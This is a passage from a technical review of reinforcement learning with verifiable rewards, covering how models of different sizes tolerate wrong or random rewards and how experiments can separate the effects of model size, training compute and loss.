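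Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. But on MATH-500, random rewards and rewards for the model's common wrong answers had raised its score. These experiments used rewards that were entirely random or entirely wrong, so they don't directly test Qwen's tolerance of 70% wrong answers.

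They also found that part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 comes from adapting to the format of the questions. The base Qwen models do much worse when questions are in a chat format, and reinforcement learning mostly restores the score they get without that format. Rahman and colleagues used a chat format with both base Qwen models and instruction-tuned Llama models, so some of Qwen's large gains from training on eight problems may have little to do with learning mathematics.

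The graph tasks are the main study's best check on memorization because a program generates them. On these tasks, Qwen lost its tolerance of 50% wrong answers. Its tolerance on mathematics could have come from memorized problems, or it could have been trained on too little text about graph tasks to reason well about them. The Llama experiment favours the second explanation, though not conclusively. The extra mathematical text in that experiment might also have contained test problems, but training on it without the reasoning traces brought little improvement.

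### Problems that small models never solve

The graph tasks show the clearest sign of a size effect. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters never solved one in 16 attempts, so Rahman and colleagues could run this part of the study only with models of 7 and 8 billion. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets at least one success in 57% of groups. At a success rate of 1% this falls to 8%, and at 0.1% to less than 1%.

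*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) calculates how long a model takes to escape such a start. In RLVR, the model learns from its successes, so when its chance of success, p, is small, successes are rare and each update is weak. Under the paper's assumptions, p grows at a rate proportional to p², so the time to reach a useful level is proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting chance. Training directly on the right answers makes p grow at a rate proportional to p, so the time is proportional to log(1/p₀). Lowering p₀ from 1% to 0.01% makes the start of RLVR about 100 times longer, but only about doubles the time with direct training.

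This delay can turn a small difference between models into a complete one, so the failure may lie in the training method. Lin and Ie devised a method between GRPO and direct training that strengthens the updates on problems the model rarely solves. With it, a Qwen3 model with only 600 million parameters learned from three sets of questions where GRPO made no progress from the same starting point. Strengthening these updates also makes training less resistant to wrong labels. When 20% of the labels in one dataset were wrong, the intermediate method lost less than one point, but the version closest to direct training lost six or seven.

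The graph result doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of compute. Qwen's models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so the 7-billion-parameter model used almost five times as much compute as the 1.5-billion one. Graph tasks are also rare in ordinary text, and Huang and colleagues found that small models often fail to learn rare material until it becomes more common. A few worked examples before reinforcement learning might be enough for the small models to start learning these tasks.

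### When 29 examples are enough

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a sharper difference between sizes. It examines instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models trained on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, which writes long step-by-step solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance that usually requires extensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out traces fell.

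To test whether the larger model's advantage came from having more weights to adjust, the study trained the 32-billion-parameter model through a small add-on (a rank-1 LoRA) with only about 10 million trainable weights, 0.03% of the full number. The model still improved substantially, so its advantage came from what it had already learned.

The threshold could lie anywhere between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and testing the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would narrow that range. Parameter count and training compute also rise together across these models. The 32-billion-parameter version has about 4.6 times as much of both as the 7-billion one.

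This result is compatible with the gains that Qwen2.5-1.5B made from eight problems. Reinforcement learning makes a model's own successful solutions more likely, while training on the 29 traces trains it to imitate a much stronger model's style. A small model may need many more examples to learn that style. Llama-3.2-3B did benefit from traces when it had 43,500 of them, about 1,500 times as many. The model size at which reasoning traces start to help may therefore depend on how many there are.

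### Conflicting results on noise

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that models can learn well from wrong answers. They examined a dataset in which Shao and others had labelled every answer as wrong. They checked the answers with GPT-5 Pro and a second model, read samples by hand, and discarded 16.4% of the data because the answers might be right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

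Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers gave scores 8.5% to 10% lower than training on clean data, no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format. The gap grew steadily with the noise rate, from 1.5% at 10% noise to 9.8% at 100%. Other researchers' methods for correcting noise didn't help at 50% noise. Ordinary human mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a database-query dataset, and five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

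This doesn't quite contradict the results of Rahman and colleagues. A model can improve on its starting score while doing worse than it would have with clean data, so a model that "tolerates" 70% wrong answers may still lose some performance. Their reported noise rate may also be too high. If 16.4% of their wrong answers were acceptable, a nominal rate of 70% would be about 59%. This error might favour Qwen in particular, because each model supplied its own wrong answers, and a model that is better at mathematics is more likely to produce a right answer that the checking program rejects.

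Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with another kind of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded it according to the tests each program passed. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result in that group of attempts with probability p.

Reversing all the results in a group reverses every advantage. If a fraction p of groups is affected, the average signal is

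(1 − p) × advantage − p × advantage = (1 − 2p) × advantage

At p = 0.3, 40% of the signal remains and still favors correct responses. At p = 0.5, only the penalty for missing code remains, because the noise left it unchanged. This explains why 50% noise was disastrous here but not for Qwen in mathematics, where wrong stored answers affect some problems and the rest keep their full signal. The effect of a given noise rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of errors.

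| Study | Model and task | Type of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5, mathematics and science | The model's most frequent wrong answer, fixed for each problem | Still improves at 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics and science | The same | Gets worse from 50% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Wrong answers written by a model, then rechecked | Loses 1.5% at 10% and 9.8% at 100% |
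| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | All results in a group reversed, chosen afresh each time | Loses 0.6 points at 20%, 2.0 at 30% and 8.4 at 40% |

Plesner and colleagues also compared two model sizes. At 40% noise, their first runs gave a best score of 0.769 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.804 for the 4-billion one, which suggested that the smaller model was more tolerant. When they added more seeds for the larger model, its average rose to 0.817 and the order reversed. Scores at this noise rate had a standard deviation of 0.035 between seeds, as large as the original gap. They conclude that their data don't show either size to be more robust. This variation between seeds is a good reason to distrust small differences, though those between Qwen and Llama are larger.

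### Collapse without stored answers

The answers a model initially favors matter even more when there are no reference answers to check them against. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that rewards based on a model's own output make it more confident in the answers it already favors, which helps if those answers are usually right and hurts if they are usually wrong. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method of this kind. The timing of the decline depended on what the model had learned earlier, not on technical choices in the training.

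The number of problems matters too. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites that study's finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to all the problems sharing the network's weights. Majority voting makes the model surer of its preferred answer to each problem, but it can also strengthen a general bias, such as a preference for answering 0. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so its own answer settles more slowly. The shared bias doesn't slow down, because all the problems contribute to it, and with enough problems it takes over before the individual answers have settled.

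In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the model gives its preferred one with probability p. With three attempts per problem, majority voting pushes it further towards that answer with average strength

F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

This push is strongest, at about 0.096, when p is 0.79. For a model that starts below that level, the number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

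N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(0.096/F))

Here δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the bias, and λ measures how strongly the problems share it. For a model that starts at p = 0.6, F is 0.048 and the last logarithm is about 0.69. At p = 0.7, F is 0.084 and the logarithm is about 0.14, so the model can train on about five times as many problems before it collapses. Above p = 0.79, it never collapses, however many problems there are.

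Ding tested the idea in a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good causal evidence for the mechanism in that network. Collapse was also more common when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. But the formula's risk estimates were poor because training changed how strongly the problems influenced one another.

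Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems in their main tests of majority voting, which is well into the range where collapse is likely. Qwen2.5-3B might have stayed stable with 100 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have avoided collapse because it was more confident at the start, which would fit its extra mathematical training. Testing this would require comparing the two models' initial confidence and varying the number of problems for both.

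## How can intermediate model sizes locate a transition and test its cause?

To find where an ability appears, researchers test sizes between a model that fails and a model that succeeds. To find out why it appears, they have to train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, so that parameter count and compute no longer rise together. The first experiment can often use public models, but the second usually requires training new ones.

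### Halving the gap

The search starts from a bracket: the largest model that lacks the ability and the smallest one that has it. For learning from 29 reasoning traces, the bracket runs from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The next size to test is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

√(7 × 32) ≈ 15 billion parameters

The geometric mean of 7 and 32 billion parameters is about 15 billion, which differs from each end of the range by a factor of about 2.1. The ordinary average, 19.5 billion, differs from the lower end by a factor of 2.8 and from the upper end by only 1.6. Qwen2.5-14B is the public model closest to the geometric mean, so it is the one to test next. If it improves when trained on the traces, the transition lies between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and if it doesn't, between 14 and 32 billion.

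Each further test reduces the remaining gap, measured as a ratio of model sizes, to its square root. GPT-3's gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters is a factor of 13.5, which three tests would shrink to 3.7, then 1.9, then 1.4. The Qwen2.5 family has no open model inside either half of its gap, so a second test there would require training one.

A grid of sizes requires more training but shows the shape of the curve. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained 16 sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, each about √2 times the last. The same spacing would put four models between 7 and 32 billion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used a coarser set of 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with the 3-billion model chosen to lie past a transition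 reported for the Pythia models. Those sizes are enough to check whether something changes across a known transition, but they are too far apart to locate a new one precisely.

Halving works only if a larger model never loses an ability that a smaller one has. The equivalent condition held within the single training runs that Baherwani and colleagues searched this way, so they could test about eight checkpoints instead of 154. It doesn't always hold across model sizes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that public base models with more compute sometimes score lower than those with less. Performance can also fall within a single run near a boundary. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 28% on one task and later fell to 4%. It is therefore worth testing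 a second model or checkpoint on each side of an apparent transition.

Extrapolating from smaller models doesn't replace testing intermediate sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) looked for the best number of times to repeat a limited set of training text. A line through the best counts at 35 and 50 million parameters predicted about 24 repetitions at 80 million. The best count at that size was 8, which was not among the three candidates based on the prediction.

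Testing intermediate sizes can narrow the range where a transition occurs, but it can't show whether parameter count or training compute caused it if every model was trained on the same number of tokens. The Qwen2.5 models were all trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a transition between 7 and 14 billion parameters would also be a transition between about 7.6 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

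Equal token counts also mean that smaller models get more training for their size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes two Romanian language models trained on the same 131 billion tokens. That is about 791 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and about 224 for the 560-million-parameter model. The paper acknowledges that two such models can't separate the effect of size from that of the smaller model's extra training per parameter.

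### Two sizes and two compute budgets

The simplest way to separate the causes is to train models of two sizes at each of two compute budgets, all on the same mixture of text. The table gives one such set. The last two columns show the losses that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts, first with the published constants and then with the later re-fit.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, published | Loss, re-fit |
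|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 400 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 25 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 1,600 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 100 | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.14 | 2.16 |

The first two models are the most useful pair because they differ fourfold in size but have the same training compute and, under the published constants, nearly the same loss. If only the larger one has the ability, compute can't explain the difference, and loss could explain it only if the threshold fell in the narrow gap between the two models' losses.

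Suppose the transition lies between 1 and 4 billion parameters if size is the cause, and between the two budgets if compute is. The explanations then predict the following:

| Explanation | 1 billion, 400 billion tokens | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 1 billion, 1.6 trillion tokens | 4 billion, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Compute | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
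| Loss, threshold between 2.25 and 2.20 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Loss, threshold between 2.20 and 2.14 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Data content | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| Chance | Varies by seed | Varies by seed | Varies by seed | Varies by seed |

The second and third rows are identical, so results from these four models can't always show whether the transition depends on compute or loss. Adding a much smaller model trained for much longer solves this, as in the earlier example. With 400 million parameters and 4 trillion tokens, it would use as much compute as the two larger runs, but its predicted loss would be the highest of the five under both sets of constants (2.29 under the published set).

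The row in which only the last model succeeds is also ambiguous, because either a loss threshold or a need for both a large enough network and enough training text could explain it.

Researchers have to measure the losses, because the two sets of constants rank the middle two models differently. The re-fit gives the 4-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens a slightly lower loss than the 1-billion-parameter model with 1.6 trillion. A loss threshold between those two values would produce the pattern in the first row, and a researcher who trusted the published constants would mistake it for a threshold in size.

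A more direct test of loss is to compare two models of different sizes that have exactly the same loss. To match the loss of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model would need about 580 billion tokens under the published constants and 2.5 trillion under the re-fit. These estimates are too far apart to choose the token count in advance, so the practical method is to produce finished models at several points in the smaller model's run and pick the one whose measured loss matches the larger model's.

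Training all four models takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thirteenth of what GPT-3 took. But comparing them can reveal the cause only if the transition falls between them, so that some fail and others succeed. For an ability that appears at around 15 billion parameters, researchers would need far more compute to train larger models, or an easier version of the task. Using more than 29 reasoning traces, for example, might bring the transition down to between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They would then be assuming that the transition has the same cause in the easier version as in the original.

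### The closest published test

Qi, Nie and colleagues (*EvoLM*, 2025) came close to this design. They trained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on educational web text, then trained each on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They fine-tuned these models on 100,000 mathematical questions with answers, then used reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The scores below are averages over two mathematics tests, and the losses come from the published constants.

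| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 | 2.41 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 9.6 × 10^20 | 2.34 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.29 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.27 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
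| 4 billion | 160 billion | 3.8 × 10^21 | 2.21 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The larger model did worse than all three smaller ones when trained on 80 billion tokens, but its fine-tuned score almost doubled when it was trained on 160 billion. Size alone can't explain this, but a compute threshold between 1.9 and 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP or a loss threshold between 2.27 and 2.21 could.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would help decide between these explanations, but the table doesn't include one. It would use as much compute as the last model in the table and have a predicted loss of 2.25. If it made the same jump, compute would be the better explanation, and if it didn't, loss or a combination of model size and amount of training text would be.

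Qi and colleagues suggest that size starts to help once pretraining reaches diminishing returns, which they put at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. That doesn't quite fit their result, because 160 billion tokens is only 40 per parameter for the larger model.

The compute figures for the equal pair also leave out the 50 billion extra tokens, which took four times as much compute to process with the larger model. With those tokens included, the 4-billion-parameter model used about 40% more compute than the 1-billion-parameter one and still did worse. The jump nearly disappeared on tests outside mathematics, where the larger model's score after fine-tuning rose only from 24.8% to 27.9%. It would take more seeds to show how much of the jump in mathematics would recur.

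### Unfinished runs

The 400-billion-token model needs its own training run if the learning rate follows the usual "cosine" schedule. A model taken from the middle of the 1.6-trillion-token run would have been trained with different learning rates, because the planned length of a run affects the rate at every step, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains.

The error can be larger than the effect researchers are looking for. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training small language models, reports a loss of 3.188 for a model whose learning rate was never lowered and 3.125 for one trained with a full cosine schedule. That gap of 0.063 is nearly three times the 0.023 difference predicted between the first two models of the design. The gap is about 2% of the loss and might shrink as the loss falls, but 2% of a loss of 2.28 is still about 0.05. An unfinished 1-billion-parameter model would look worse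 than it is, and the comparison would seem to show an effect of size.

Du and colleagues avoided this by giving each of their 28 smaller models its own schedule, and Qi and colleagues used only the final checkpoint of each run. Both methods require a separate training run for every token count.

A constant learning rate reduces the compute this takes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the rate over the first 2,000 steps and then holding it steady. To get a finished model, the developers copy the current one and lower the rate to zero while training the copy, as the main run continues. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that lowering the rate over the last 20% of steps matches a well-tuned cosine schedule almost exactly for runs of different lengths.

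For the 1-billion-parameter models, the copy would branch off at 320 billion tokens and finish at 400 billion. The main run would continue to 1.28 trillion and then finish at 1.6 trillion. Together they would process 1.68 trillion tokens instead of the 2 trillion that two separate runs would need. The two finished models would share their starting weights and early training text, so researchers should treat them as a pair, not as independent runs. This is an advantage for studying how longer training changes the same model.

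The evidence conflicts on how short the final decay phase can be. A 5% phase was nearly enough in one 20-billion-token run, but in *IMU-1* a 10% phase ended with a higher loss than no decay at all. The best constant learning rate may also depend on the length of the run, as *Survey of Optimizers* notes. A short pilot at each model size can check both the phase length and the rate.

### Scores and seeds

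An apparent transition in accuracy is worth explaining only if it also shows up in a continuous score. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the log-probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong one. For written solutions, they can use the fraction of repeated attempts that succeed. Rahman and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, so each problem had 17 possible scores instead of two.

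More attempts at each problem don't make up for having few problems. The AIME competition tests that Rahman and colleagues used have 30 problems each. If a model solves half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems alone can reach 9 percentage points. With the 500 problems in MATH-500, it is at most about 2 points. Giving every model the same problems and comparing them problem by problem reduces this error.

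Even with a good score, one run per model isn't enough if the outcome depends on the seed. Suppose five of ten seeds succeed. The 95% range for the true success rate is

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 50% ± 31 points

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Halving that uncertainty takes 40 seeds. If all ten fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, so ten failures are weak evidence that a size is too small ever to succeed.

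Ten seeds per model are enough to detect a large difference between two models. If the models were equally good, a gap at least as large as two successes against eight would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as large as three against seven about 18% of the time.

Seeds also matter for the halving search, because a wrong result at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half. If the true success rate at the midpoint is 30%, a single run will show the ability 30% of the time, while a majority of five runs will show it 16% of the time.

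It helps to choose the comparison before seeing results. In *Selecting Repetition Counts*, the researchers chose the two settings to compare and the number of seeds before they evaluated any 520-million-parameter model. They ran both settings with each of six seeds, compared the results within each pair, and then repeated the experiment with six new seeds. Models of different sizes don't start with the same weights even when they share a seed, but researchers can still give them the same text in the same order.

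### Shape and tuning

A larger network has more layers, wider layers or both, so parameter count never changes alone. Porian and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth between 32 and 64 in all 16 of their models, which at least avoids comparing a shallow small model with a deep large one. A stronger check is to train two versions of the larger model with the same parameter count, one deeper and one wider. If only one has the ability, parameter count is not the cause.

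Attention heads need a separate test because widening a network requires adding heads or making each head larger, and Baherwani and colleagues found that these changes have different effects. On their bit task, a model with 128 heads of the smallest possible size still learned the answer, but on their other task, models with such small heads learned much more slowly. A 1-billion-parameter model with as many heads as the 4-billion-parameter one would show whether the number of heads explains the difference between the two sizes.

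Tuning at only one model size can make size appear to have an effect when it has none. Porian and colleagues showed how this happens by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' advice and then correcting it step by step. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a. The table gives their results on one of two text collections, and the last column shows how much larger the best model becomes when compute grows a hundredfold.

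| Setup | Exponent a | Growth of best size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Following Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 10 times |

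The warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises, originally lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models reached their best token count before it ended. The batch size, the amount of text in each update, was also too large for these models, so they received only a few hundred updates. Correcting these settings lowered the loss of small models considerably but hardly changed that of large ones, so without the corrections the small models would have looked less capable than they were.

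Porian and colleagues set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters. They tested learning rates and batch sizes on models with 5 to 108 million parameters and projected the best values to larger sizes. Their projections assume 20 tokens per parameter, but the models in the two-by-two design are trained on 25 to 1,600, so researchers would need to recheck the settings for the longest runs.

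Two models that seem to have equal compute may not if researchers leave the output layer out of the count. Porian and colleagues found that omitting it underestimated compute by about 10% for their largest models and 90% for their smallest. In a 1-billion-parameter model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output layer has about 205 million weights.

Using public models avoids the cost of training new ones but reintroduces differences in training text, tokenizer and later training. *Prescriptive Scaling* reports a decline in scores with more compute that is based partly on comparing different model families. It also found that the best scores reached after further training rise much more consistently with compute. This trend is useful for forecasting what developers can achieve with a given compute budget, but it can't identify a cause because the best scores at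 different budgets may come from different families.

### A plan for noisy rewards

The same design can test whether tolerance of wrong rewards depends on size, compute or loss. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen still improved on mathematics with 70% wrong answers, while Llama's results declined from 50%. These families differ in too many ways to show why. A cleaner test would use seven new models trained on one mixture of text, including intermediate models with 2 billion parameters:

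| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.28 |
| 2 billion | 200 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.25 |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.25 |
| 400 million | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.29 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.20 |
| 2 billion | 800 billion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.16 |
| 4 billion | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 2.14 |

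The second and third models match in both compute and predicted loss, though one is twice the size of the other. With five pretraining seeds each, the seven models would take about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 times the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Models must be able to solve some problems before reinforcement learning can help them. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 6% on a set of word problems without extra mathematical text and 21% with it. Including such text as a fixed share of the pretraining mixture is better than adding it afterwards, because an extra 50 billion tokens would add half again to the compute used to train the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. All the models would then receive the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

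**Problems and wrong answers.** In Rahman and colleagues' study, each model had its own problems and wrong answers. This experiment would instead train all seven models on the same 2,048 newly generated problems, chosen so that every model solves each one in some but not all of 16 attempts. The wrong answer to each problem would be the most common mistake across all the models' attempts. A smaller set of runs could then use each model's own mistakes. If the models' results differ only in those runs, the cause is the kind of mistake each model makes.

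**Noise rates and runs.** The seven noise rates would be 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Most lie between 0.5 and 0.9 because the earlier results suggest that tolerance breaks down there. An eighth condition would reward only the required answer format, to measure how much a model gains without learning any mathematics. With two reinforcement-learning seeds for each pretrained model, the total would be 560 runs.

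With Rahman and colleagues' settings, each run has 496 updates of 64 problems, so it goes through the problem set 15.5 times. All 560 runs together would add only about 2% to the pretraining compute, so adding noise rates takes far less compute than adding pretraining seeds. The learning rate needs tuning with correct rewards at each model size, because a rate that suits one size may make another look intolerant of noise.

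**Measuring tolerance.** For each model, the gain at noise rate γ is

G(γ) = score after training at noise rate γ − score after training on format alone

The measure of tolerance is γ½, the noise rate at which the model loses half the gain it makes with correct rewards:

G(γ½) = G(0) / 2

Suppose a model scores 20% after training on format alone and 40% with correct rewards. Half the gain would put it at 30%. If it scores 32% at a noise rate of 0.7 and 26% at 0.8, a straight line between those points crosses 30% at

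γ½ = 0.7 + 0.1 × (32 − 30) / (32 − 26) ≈ 0.73

This measure doesn't penalize a small model for having a lower ceiling. But it means little when the gain from correct rewards is small, so researchers should set a minimum gain beforehand, such as 5 points. A model below the minimum has failed to learn from correct rewards, which is a different problem from failing to tolerate noise. A model that still keeps more than half its gain at 0.9 gets the value "above 0.9".

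*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, examines whether learning collapses beyond a certain noise rate. If it does, the score will drop steeply between two neighbouring rates, and researchers can narrow down the location of the drop by testing the rate midway between them, as with model sizes.

Researchers can then fit γ½ with three separate straight lines, against log N, log C and measured loss. Each line has two adjustable numbers, so none fits better just because it is more flexible. Zhao and Ren recommend testing a fitted curve on scales left out of the fit. With seven models, researchers can fit each line to six and predict the seventh, leaving out each model in turn. The quantity with the smallest average error is the best predictor. An S-shaped curve would describe a sharp transition better, but it needs about four adjustable numbers, too many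 for seven models to determine well.

A combined fit can show whether more than one quantity matters:

γ½ = a + b × log N + c × log D

If only size matters, c is zero. If only compute matters, b equals c, because log C is log N plus log D plus a constant. If loss matters, b is larger than c wherever an extra percent of parameters lowers the loss more than an extra percent of tokens. In that case, the published constants imply that b/c would be about 1.2 for the 2-billion-parameter model with 200 billion tokens, close to the ratio of 1 expected if only compute matters. The ratio would be about 4.8 for the 400-million-parameter model with 4 trillion tokens, so the plan includes this inefficient run to help distinguish the effect of loss from that of compute.

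**Results that would refute each account.** Researchers should write these down before training starts:

| Account | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Size alone | The 1-billion-parameter model is clearly more tolerant after 1.6 trillion tokens than after 400 billion |
| Compute alone | The 400-million-parameter model is clearly less tolerant than the 4-billion-parameter one with the same compute |
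| Loss alone | Two models with the same measured loss, such as those with 2 and 4 billion parameters at the lower budget, clearly differ |
| Data content | Changing the share of mathematical text and worked solutions at one size leaves tolerance unchanged |
| Chance alone | Seeds agree within each model, but the models differ |

Testing the effect of data content requires two or three extra models, for instance with 2 billion parameters each, trained on 200 billion tokens with different shares of mathematical text. If the researchers found no effect, that would be evidence against an effect only for the kinds of text they varied.

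The smallest difference in γ½ that the experiment can detect depends on how much γ½ varies between seeds. If its standard deviation is 0.05, five pretraining seeds per model are enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.1. The gap between Qwen and Llama on mathematics was roughly 0.2, so the experiment should detect an effect that large. If all seven models have about the same γ½, neither a fourfold difference in compute nor a tenfold difference in size would explain a gap like the one between Qwen and Llama, at least at this scale.
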